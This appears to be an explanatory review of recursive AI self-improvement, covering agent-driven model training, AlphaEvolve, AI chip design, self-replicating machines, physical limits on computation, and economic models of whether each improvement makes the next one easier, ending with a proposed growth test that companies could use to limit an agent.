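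In round 3, the agents worked on equation puzzles, which they had identified as a weakness of the model, and raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. The overall internal score jumped, but the competition score hardly moved. When they gave equation puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the competition score didn't. The system concluded that its internal test was no longer a good guide. For round 4 it sought changes that would raise the competition score even if they lowered the internal one, and it got its best result.

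Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. It is a real achievement, but people had already written fixed rules that made the competition score decisive and marked a gap between the two scores as worth attention. Without an outside score, the system could not have detected that round 3's record score reflected little real improvement. The outside score also guided the search after every round, so 0.86 may slightly overstate how well the model would do on fresh puzzles.

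In Han and colleagues' terms, the NVIDIA model was the learner, and the coding agents and their instructions were the improver. The instructions improved from round to round, so there was some recursion. But the newly trained model never became one of the coding agents, and every round started from the same human-checked setup rather than from the previous round's winner. The system also trained versions with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there were no human results to compare them with. Only one such campaign has been run so far, on one kind of puzzle, and nobody has repeated it.

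### AlphaEvolve and its own model

One agent, at Google, has sped up the training of the models it runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced this agent, in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The agent made a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This took days of automated experiments, where experts would have needed weeks.

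These two figures imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Even making it infinitely fast would save only about 5%, so further gains have to come from other parts of the process. If each improvement AlphaEvolve found cut the training time by 1%, it would need about 69 improvements to halve it. A shorter training run makes the model more skilful only if the company uses the saving for more training or experiments.

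AlphaEvolve has had larger successes on other tasks. It sped up another widely used routine by up to 32.5% and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it improved on the best known answer in about 20% and matched it in about 75%.

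A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had become a regular tool in the company's infrastructure, including in chip design. In two days it found better rules for managing a computer's cache, which had previously taken people months. The agent kept finding improvements in new areas, but the update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so there is no public evidence on whether the agent's improvement of the model it runs on has sped up or slowed down.

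People set AlphaEvolve's goals, and doing so is difficult. They have to supply a problem description and a first program, then find a score that leads to what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and adjusting how the system rewarded solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar routine in safety research. The team ran a small search, worked out why results on separate data lagged behind the score the system was maximising, and only then ran a larger search.

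### How much depends on the evaluator

In their survey, Chen and colleagues also rank evaluators by reliability, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that the more reliable the evaluator, the stronger the self-improvement people have demonstrated. They cite an influential result that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse by trying. By 2026, nearly all the new systems they reviewed for revising a model's answers relied on some external check.

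The experiments above fit this pattern fairly well. Coding agents improved against tests that run the code, while the fixed AI reviewer eventually accepted everything. But the sizes of the reported gains don't follow the ranking. Iacob and colleagues got their most impressive ratio, 1.86 times as many accepted papers, from a panel of AI reviewers, and one of their smallest gains from executable tests on Polyglot. A weak evaluator can make a small improvement look big, so gains under different evaluators aren't comparable.

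The difficulty of measuring improvement may also explain part of the survey's finding. Researchers can prove that a system has improved only where a reliable evaluator exists, so a system that lacks one might improve just as much without anyone being able to show it. This can't fully explain the pattern, because an agent needs feedback to choose between changes, but it would make the pattern look stronger than it is.

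A reliable evaluator can also measure the wrong thing. Amazon's internal test presumably marked every puzzle correctly in round 3, but its scores still predicted competition results poorly. The ranking covers how far we can trust a score, but not whether the score is worth raising.

Good evaluation takes a lot of compute, which is a reason to look for substitutes. In the two DeepSWE searches, about 70% of all tokens went on testing agents to choose between them. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) proposes that agents inspect the code of different changes and combine the compatible ones, without running any benchmark tasks to decide what to keep. The search would then need less compute, but this approach moves towards the bottom of Chen and colleagues' ranking.

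Recursive self-improvement is still rare outside software. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (November 2026), a survey of agents that act in simulated or physical worlds, found that most of the systems it reviewed improve themselves in some way, but few revise the process that produces the improvements.

Chen and colleagues divide the work that still requires people into checking results and deciding what is worth evaluating. Better evaluators could take over the checking, but Chen and colleagues' ranking doesn't help with deciding what to evaluate. For example, a proof checker can confirm any correct formal proof an agent gives it, but somebody still has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

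## Redesigning hardware: chips, factories, robots and physical limits

An agent whose skills grow without bound needs ever more memory, so it will eventually need more hardware as well as new software. That hardware has to be built and maintained, not just designed. Suppose the coding agent designs a chip that would run its model twice as fast. The design is only a file, and turning it into a chip takes a factory full of extremely complicated machines, very pure silicon, dozens of other materials and a great deal of electricity. The chip then has to go into a server, in a building with power and cooling, and somebody has to replace parts as they wear out.

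An agent that redesigned its own hardware without help would have to design it, mine and refine the materials, manufacture and assemble the parts, supply the energy and make the repairs. In late 2026, AI does a growing share of the design and very little of the rest.

### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide recursive self-improvement into three loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine raw materials, build factories and make more chips. All three loops produce more capable AI, which can do the same work better.

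The room for progress can be measured in *effective compute*, where halving the computing a training method needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a leading model | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
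| Chip production | years to build new factories | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold with solar power on Earth, 10<sup>14</sup>-fold with the Sun's whole output |

The estimates come from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note that leaves out human obstacles such as regulation. The software estimate starts from the learning a human brain does in a lifetime, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Forethought guesses that the first AI as good as top human experts will take 10<sup>29</sup>, so AI could become 100,000 times more efficient by matching the brain. It then multiplies that by 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn.

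This figure depends heavily on the guess. If such an AI took only 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the gap to the brain would be a hundredfold, and the total room would shrink from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup>.

Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Collecting all the Sun's light in space would increase that supply by another factor of a billion.

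Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, since AI companies own all the data they need and can test results quickly. Chip technology should take longer because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside a few companies, and the experiments involve physical materials. Production comes last because it needs capable robots. Events so far fit this order, as AI already does much of the coding in the software loop, while its work on chips is mostly design.

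### Chip design by AI

Google has used AI for several years to help design the chips that run its AI. One step in designing a chip is placing its large blocks, such as memories. Bad placement means longer wires, which waste time and energy. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) reported a program that produced a layout in under six hours, a task that took engineers months.

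The program, later named AlphaChip, puts the blocks on a grid one at a time. After the last block, another routine positions the small components, and AlphaChip gets a score based on wire length, density and congestion. It learns by trial and error which placements score well. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that it learns inefficiently because it gets no feedback until the layout is complete.

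Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman". The Google team's *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) reports that three further generations of the company's AI processors used AlphaChip's layouts. It also reports that AlphaChip laid out a larger share of the blocks in each generation and beat human experts by a wider margin.

Outside researchers have not been able to confirm this. When a group at the University of California, San Diego, first tested the method, Google objected that the group had skipped the training on earlier chips, used too little computing power and stopped too soon. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues responded with new tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). They started from the trained weights that Google released, doubled the recommended amount of training and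 added more modern test chips. AlphaChip still did worse than human experts and worse than *simulated annealing*, a decades-old method that shuffles blocks at random, keeps the changes that help, and sometimes accepts a bad one to avoid getting stuck. Both alternatives also used far less computing power.

Cheng and colleagues have published their tests so that others can repeat them, but Google had not released all its code and data by November 2025. Google's best evidence is that it keeps using AlphaChip's layouts in its own processors, where it has little reason to use bad ones. This suggests that AlphaChip is useful to Google, but not that it beats the best alternative. A recursive process would also require the better processors to lead to a better AlphaChip, which no one has shown.

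Google's AlphaEvolve, the agent that sped up Gemini's training, also rewrote part of a matrix multiplication circuit in 2025. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve removed bits that the calculation didn't need. Google checked that the circuit still gave correct results and planned to use it in a coming processor. Like the faster training routine, this was a small improvement to a system that people had designed.

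By 2026 AI was doing larger parts of the work. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, from design to production in nine months with help from OpenAI's models. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that this halved the usual development time. In November OpenAI said that its models had optimised circuits used in the chip and improved the designs of some general-purpose processor cores. People ran the project, but if models running on Jalapeño help to design its successor, the combined system of engineers and models will have completed one cycle of self-improvement.

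In two other projects, AI did more of the design work. The start-up Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that two people had written a specification for an AI chip called Redwood, and that the company's AI system had designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the company expects Redwood to deliver 3.4 times as much performance per watt as a small Nvidia computer for robots. A model running on Redwood also found ways to improve the chip's timing and software, which is a direct example of hardware feedback, although the article doesn't say how large the improvements were.

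The other project is a processor called Frostbite. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that it achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) explains that people chose 25 programs for the chip to run well and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. On the other 15, the advantage fell to 3.83 times, so part of the 4.59 figure came from tuning to those ten programs.

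Nobody had manufactured either chip when these figures came out. Redwood was running on a reprogrammable chip that imitated its circuits, and the comparison with Nvidia's product is a projection. Frostbite's results came from pre-manufacture tests.

Ricursive Intelligence has the most explicit plan for a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips train stronger AI. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded the company in 2025. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, quotes Goldie as aiming to create this loop by cutting chip design from two or three years to weeks. By January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion and had fewer than ten employees.

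The main published result so far is a language model. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that the company trained the model from scratch for $32 million, and that the model beat all other American models with freely available weights on a test of coding agents. The company says it built the model "to begin closing the loop", and a variant powers its chip design platform. But the announcement describes no chip from that platform, and Ricursive designed the model to train and run on Nvidia's hardware.

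Manufacturing time, like slow experiments, limits the benefit of faster thinking. If a new chip takes nine months to design and six to manufacture and install, cutting the design time to two weeks shortens the cycle from 15 months to about six and a half, so new chips arrive a little more than twice as often.

### Factories and robots

Chip factories are already among the most automated in the world. Machines carry and process the silicon wafers, but people maintain and adjust the equipment. People also build the factories, make the equipment and run most of the supply chain behind it. Robots have also long helped make other robots. At a plant owned by the Japanese company Fanuc, they have done so since the early 2000s, sometimes for weeks with nobody present. The plant still depends on outside deliveries of chips, metals and magnets.

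AI might expand production before robots can replace manual workers. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI will first direct human workers, because this requires better thinking but not better robots. For example, an AI could guide an inexperienced technician through repairing a machine. The gains would end once people were working as efficiently as they can, and demand for more physical labour would then encourage companies to develop robots. Until then, chip production could help improve AI, but the process would still involve millions of people.

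### Machines that copy and repair themselves

A machine that builds a copy of itself from finished parts, as in von Neumann's tank, does much less than one that also finds and refines its own raw materials. Taylor and Dorin call the second kind completely self-reproducing, and they see no obvious theoretical reason why such a machine would be impossible. They add that no single machine has to do everything, because a group of different machines could together build a copy of each member.

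Real examples are far more modest. In the 1950s Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, made wooden blocks that could hook together in more than one way. When he shook a tray of loose blocks containing one linked pair, others linked up in the same pattern. This is reproduction of a kind, but the "parent" is only two joined blocks, and the copies form from blocks that are already made.

In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard and colleagues reported that *xenobots* could reproduce. Xenobots are clumps of a few thousand frog cells that swim using tiny beating hairs. In a dish of loose frog stem cells, they pushed cells into piles, and within days the larger piles grew into new swimming clumps that could sometimes do the same. The process usually died out after a generation or two. A computer search for better shapes suggested a C, and C-shaped xenobots reproduced for up to four generations.

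Xenobots depend heavily on people. The researchers supplied fresh cells for each generation and cut the C shapes by hand. The frog cells also already had everything they needed to live and grow hairs. Repeated redesign would require the offspring to inherit the improved shape, but they grew into round clumps.

Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described a different approach, "robot metabolism", in 2025. Their robots grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. Each part is a motorised bar that can lengthen, shorten and attach to others with magnets. Separate bars joined into flat shapes, which then folded into a tetrahedron. One tetrahedron picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots could also drop a bar with a dead battery and replace it.

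These robots changed their own bodies, and one of the changes measurably improved them. But people manufactured every bar, including its motors, battery and electronics, and controlled the robots' movements. Such a robot can grow only while someone keeps supplying bars.

### Why the last few per cent matter

A system's *closure* is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print its own parts, could make about half of them, not counting nuts and bolts. Its owner had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the new printer. A 1980 NASA study proposed a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. The goal was a closure of over 90%, with Earth supplying the rest.

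A self-replicating factory can keep doubling only if its closure, the share of its own mass it can produce locally, is 100% or if its shipments of the remaining parts double too. Suppose the factory receives one tonne of parts a year from Earth and can find everything else locally. At 90% closure, the shipment is enough for 10 tonnes of new machinery. At 99% it is enough for 100 tonnes, and at 99.9% for 1,000. In all three cases the factory grows by a fixed amount each year, however large it already is.

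The missing parts are also likely to be the hardest to make. Chips are a tiny part of a robot's weight, but the machines that print the most advanced ones each have around 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. A factory that could make every part of its robots except the chips might have a closure of over 99% by weight and still need most of the world's semiconductor industry.

That industry is part of the world economy, which has complete closure apart from sunlight. The world economy makes all its own machines, including those that make chips, but its parts include eight billion people. The hard part is replacing the people without losing closure.

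Forethought calculates that two fruit flies could become about 200 in eight days, doubling roughly every day. Since each fly has a brain, this is evidence that physics allows computing hardware to multiply that fast. Forethought admits that it is a weak guide to chips, because fly brains can't be loaded with new software. The flies also get their sugar and protein ready-made from other organisms, so they produce less of what they need themselves than it appears.

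### The minimum energy of computing

Even a factory with complete closure runs into physical limits, and one of these applies to every chip it could make. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum energy per erasure is $1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693$, or about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures.

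Ordinary chips erase information all the time. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. The lost information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Current chips use far more energy than this. The table compares figures from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) with Landauer's minimum for one bit.

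| Step in a current chip | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10<sup>-16</sup> to 10<sup>-13</sup> | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10<sup>-13</sup> | 50 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10<sup>-12</sup> | 1.7 billion |

An arithmetic operation erases many bits, so chips are somewhat closer to the limit than the middle row suggests. Forethought assumes about ten erasures for each 8-bit operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. The best chips perform about 10<sup>13</sup>, leaving room for a three-million-fold improvement.

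Most of that room for improvement is out of reach for conventional silicon chips. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to store a bit reliably, and charging the wires between transistors takes even more. Ho and colleagues estimate that these chips could become about 200 times more efficient, with a wide margin of error. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

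Cooling chips on Earth doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 3 K, erasing a bit releases a hundredth as much heat as at 300 K. But even a perfect refrigerator would need 99 times that much energy to move the heat to surroundings at 300 K, so the total is the same.

According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the only way around Landauer's limit is to avoid erasing information. A *reversible* computer does this by using gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that such gates can carry out any computation. But the computer has to keep its intermediate results or undo them by running its steps backwards, and real circuits save energy this way only if they switch slowly.

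Energy also limits a self-improving agent long before its chips are perfect. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives ceilings on the rate of improvement from a site's power, cooling and bandwidth. A data centre with one gigawatt of power and today's best chips can do at most 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second. Even at Landauer's limit, it could do only 3 × 10<sup>28</sup>. If each gain takes some minimum amount of computing, the agent cannot reach infinite skill in a finite time under such a ceiling, but it could keep improving for as long as the power lasts.

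### A kilogram of matter

Reversible computers have a speed limit too. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from a result in quantum mechanics. A system with average energy $E$ can perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

elementary operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule seconds. One kilogram of matter contains $mc^2$, or $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, which gives a maximum of $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. This is energy that the computer contains, and reversible operations don't use it up. Splitting the work between many processors makes no difference, since each gets less energy and runs more slowly.

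An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second. Even if each counts as 10,000 elementary operations, Lloyd's limit is more than 10<sup>31</sup> times higher.

Nobody is likely to get near this limit. Nearly all the energy in ordinary matter is locked up in the mass of its particles, and a computer that used it all would be like a perfectly controlled nuclear explosion. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of a thousand for a computer that works in parallel and a billion for one that works in sequence. For a more realistic design that stores each bit on an atomic nucleus and works in sequence, it gives a limit of 10<sup>39</sup> operations per second.

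Once its computers reached these limits, an agent could increase its computing speed only by adding matter or energy.

### The speed of light

An agent can't collect matter faster than light travels. If it sets out in every direction at the speed of light $c$, then after time $t$ it can have reached only the matter inside a sphere of radius $ct$. If $\rho$ is the average density of matter,

$$M(t) \le \frac{4}{3}\pi\rho\,(ct)^3$$

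So the amount of matter within reach grows at most as the cube of time, or eightfold each time the agent's age doubles.

No process can keep doubling at regular intervals indefinitely under this limit. Suppose an agent starts with one tonne of machinery and doubles it every year. After about 130 years it would need as much matter as our whole galaxy contains. The galaxy has over a hundred billion stars, and the agent's fastest probes would have passed only tens of thousands of them by then. Growth with the cube of time would still be unbounded if matter never ran out, but it would be far slower than exponential growth.

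The same speed limit makes very large computers slow to coordinate. An H100 chip runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle. A computer the size of the Earth would need over 40 milliseconds, or nearly 80 million cycles, to send a signal from one side to the other. As an agent grows larger, it therefore becomes more like a community of minds that communicate slowly than a single mind.

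### Computing forever

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to go on thinking forever with a finite supply of energy. Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature, so a computer can do more operations with each joule if it waits for the universe to cool. Suppose it performs a trillion operations at one temperature, then another trillion each time the temperature halves. If the first trillion uses one unit of energy, the endless series uses 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds two units. The computer has to work more and more slowly, but its time is not limited.

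Waste heat is a problem for this plan because a very cold computer radiates so slowly that it eventually produces heat faster than it can lose it. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the computer repeatedly works for a while and then shuts down until it has cooled, with longer and longer shutdowns.

Dyson's plan requires the surroundings to get colder without limit. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and two years later Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman criticized the plan in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts Dyson's reply that the core of his argument survives if analogue computers replace digital ones. But it also cites later writing in which Dyson says the plan fails if the acceleration continues.

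Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, worked out how much computing such a universe allows. Galaxies more than about 14 billion light years away recede faster than light, so they lie beyond a horizon and no signal from them will ever arrive. Quantum theory implies that this horizon gives off an extremely faint glow, which sets a lowest temperature:

$$T = \frac{\hbar H}{2\pi k_B} \approx 3 \times 10^{-30}\ \text{K}$$

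where $H$ is the expansion rate. The cost of a bit therefore stops falling at about $2.6 \times 10^{-53}$ joules.

The supply of energy is finite as well. Krauss and Starkman imagine self-copying machines that spread out at almost the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The expansion carries distant matter out of range and weakens the returning beams, so only about 1/64 of the energy now inside the horizon would arrive, roughly $3.5 \times 10^{67}$ joules. Dividing this by the minimum cost per bit gives

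$$1.35 \times 10^{120}\ \text{bits}$$

as the most information that any civilisation could process at one place in the whole future of the universe. If the machines did their computing where they found the matter and sent only the results home, they would manage about a sixth as much, because they would soon lose contact.

Reversible computing doesn't clearly remove this limit. A learning system with finite memory eventually has to erase something, if only to correct errors. Krauss and Starkman get the same number when they calculate how much information the collected energy could store. With memory limited to that amount and no outside input, a computer that never erased anything would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself.

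The limit is much tighter if the acceleration of the universe's expansion gets stronger, but Dyson's plan might work after all if the acceleration eventually fades. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* describes *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* as an attempt to show that hibernation could still work in models that go beyond the simplest kind of acceleration. Some recent galaxy surveys contain hints that the acceleration may be weakening, but astronomers haven't settled the matter.

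### How much room the limits leave

If Krauss and Starkman's assumptions hold, no agent can gain unbounded skill in anything that takes ever more computing. It couldn't even redesign itself an unlimited number of times, because each redesign has to process at least one bit, which allows at most about 10<sup>120</sup> redesigns. Since 10<sup>120</sup> is about 2<sup>399</sup>, Krauss and Starkman calculate that computing power can't keep doubling every 18 months for more than about 600 years.

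The nearer limits still leave a lot of room for growth. Together, Forethought's estimates for the three loops give a 10<sup>23</sup>-fold increase in effective compute with solar power on Earth, and a 10<sup>32</sup>-fold increase with the Sun's whole output. Forethought equates these increases to about eight and 11 jumps, respectively, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, assuming that ability keeps rising with effective compute as it has so far.

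As with faster chips, all this computing would help far more with some tasks than with others. If the time a problem takes doubles with each added item, the gigawatt data centre could solve a case with 100 items in about four years. All the computing that Krauss and Starkman's limit allows would only raise that to 399 items. If the time grows with the square of the number of items, the same increase in computing would raise the number the agent could handle from about 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>60</sup>.

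## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Physical limits allow enormous growth, but an agent can achieve it only if it keeps finding improvements. Every improvement makes the agent a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Progress speeds up if and only if the agent's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

### The returns model

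The economist Charles Jones published a simple model of research in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Write $S$ for the efficiency of an agent's software, so that doubling $S$ halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. On one simple measure, $S$ rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If $L$ is the amount of research effort, the growth rate of $S$ is

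$$g = k\,\frac{L^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If $\lambda = 0.6$, they make progress only 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta = 1$, each doubling of $S$ halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve.

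Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When $S$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ doubles too. The growth rate becomes

$$g = k\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$, doubling $S$ makes the researchers 1.5 times as productive but the problems twice as hard, so the next doubling takes about 1.3 times as long. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the researchers are twice as productive and the problems only 1.4 times as hard, so the next doubling takes about 0.7 times as long.

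The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ determines which way it goes. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| $r$ | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings (1,000-fold) | Forty doublings (10<sup>12</sup>-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1: explosive | 0.7 times as long as the last | 39 months | 40 months |
| Exactly 1: exponential | as long as the last | 10 years | 40 years |
| Below 1: slowing | 1.3 times as long as the last | 43 years | 120,000 years |

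In the explosive row, the doublings take 12 months, 8.4, 5.9 and so on. Their total never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months, however many there are, so under the formula $S$ becomes infinite at 40 months.

In the slowing row, $S$ still passes every level eventually. If an agent can improve at every point up to a given level, there is a slowest speed along the way, and even at that speed it reaches the level in a finite time. So the model gives unbounded growth for any value of $r$, unless we add a ceiling.

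A real agent would meet a ceiling whatever the value of $r$. Training a model takes at least one operation, so $S$ can't rise forever for a fixed level of ability. The last column of the table uses a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>, Forethought's estimate of how much software can still improve. Explosive growth could reach that limit in 40 months and then stop, while slowing growth with no ceiling would take 120,000 years to get as far. The value of $r$ therefore matters a great deal to people alive today, but it doesn't determine whether an agent's skills are unbounded.

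To estimate $r$, economists look at periods when people did the research. If human effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $S$ settles at $r$ times that rate. For example, if effort doubled every 12 months and software efficiency doubled every 20, $r$ would be 0.6. Forethought's researchers estimate that $r$ is about 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both slowing and explosive growth. Past data are hard to interpret because companies were buying more computing power while they were hiring.

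### Chalmers's premise and the objections to it

Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, a machine that is 10% more intelligent designs a successor that is another 10% more intelligent, and so on. Growth is exponential if every generation takes the same time, and explosive if faster machines also finish each generation sooner.

Chalmers thought the gains were unlikely to shrink from one generation to the next, because small differences in human ability can lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who came up with the computer when an ordinary person would have designed nothing of importance. But the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered in Turing's time, so an equally gifted person today has a harder job. Chalmers's premise does not account for that increase in difficulty.

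Toby Walsh objected in 2016 that the argument confuses being good at a task with being able to improve one's own ability at it. AlphaZero became the best chess player in the world without getting better at designing chess programs. Yampolskiy replied the following year that AI research is also a task people do, so a machine with all human abilities could do it too.

Yampolskiy's reply is right about a machine that general, and AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. But the reply shows only that the machine could take part in the next round of improvement, not how large the gain would be. Cunningham and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that AI might get very good at improving AI, as measured by AI research benchmarks, without improving much at anything else. The loop would then accelerate, but an agent in it would gain few of the skills that are useful in the rest of the economy.

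Thorstad's main objection is that ideas get harder to find. He points to computer chips, where Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the usual pace of progress took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that $\beta$ is above zero, but it doesn't show that $r$ is below 1. Over that period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes $r$ about 5. If more transistors had automatically meant more chip researchers, the same figures would have implied explosive growth.

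Thorstad replies that growth in transistor counts is not the same as growth in intelligence. In chess and weather forecasting, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce roughly steady gains in performance. If research ability rose only with the logarithm of $S$, it would eventually fall behind any power of $S$, and progress would slow however small $\beta$ was.

An agent can use better software to run more copies of itself as well as to think better, which weakens that argument. The number of copies does rise in proportion to $S$. How much the extra copies help depends on $\lambda$ and on whether they have the resources to do useful work.

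Thorstad's other objection concerns that second condition. The part of a system that is hardest to improve limits the whole. For example, slow experiments still limit research when only the thinking gets faster. In AI research, the usual candidates are human judgement and the computing power needed for experiments.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Researchers short of chips can sometimes compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If they can always do so, millions of AI researchers could keep making progress on a fixed number of chips, but if every idea needs a large experiment, most would spend their time waiting for chips.

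The *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, measures how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that wants the most research for its money will raise its computing per researcher by $\sigma$%. If $\sigma$ is above 1, each can largely replace the other. If $\sigma$ is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, just as bicycles need one frame for every two wheels, and extra researchers add nothing without extra computing.

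Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, estimated $\sigma$ in 2025 from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model $\sigma$ was about 2.6, which would let AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model it was about zero, which would mean they couldn't.

The two models measure computing differently. The basic one counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of the leading AI models, which were also growing. A laboratory with 100 times as many chips, working on AI models that need 100 times as much computing, can run no more full-scale experiments than before.

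The right unit depends on whether experiments on small models reliably predict results for large ones. Sometimes they do, and laboratories rely on them heavily, but some methods work only at large scale. In any case, data from four companies over ten years can't give a precise answer, particularly when nearly everything measured was rising at once.

### Tests for runaway growth

Jafari and colleagues propose a way to rule out runaway growth using figures that companies already collect. Write $I$ for an agent's ability and suppose it improves at a speed of at least $aI^p$, where $a$ is a constant. If $p$ is above 1, ability becomes infinite no later than

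$$T = \frac{I_0^{\,1-p}}{a(p-1)}$$

where $I_0$ is its starting level. If the speed is never more than $aI^p$ with $p$ at 1 or below, ability can't become infinite in a finite time, though it can still grow without bound. In the returns model, $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. With $I_0 = 1$ and $a = 0.1$ a year, the limit is 10 years for $p = 2$, 20 years for $p = 1.5$ and 100 years for $p = 1.1$.

A company could estimate $p$ by plotting the logarithm of the agent's speed of progress against the logarithm of its level and measuring the slope. If the slope got too close to 1, the company could limit the agent's power supply or delay the next upgrade.

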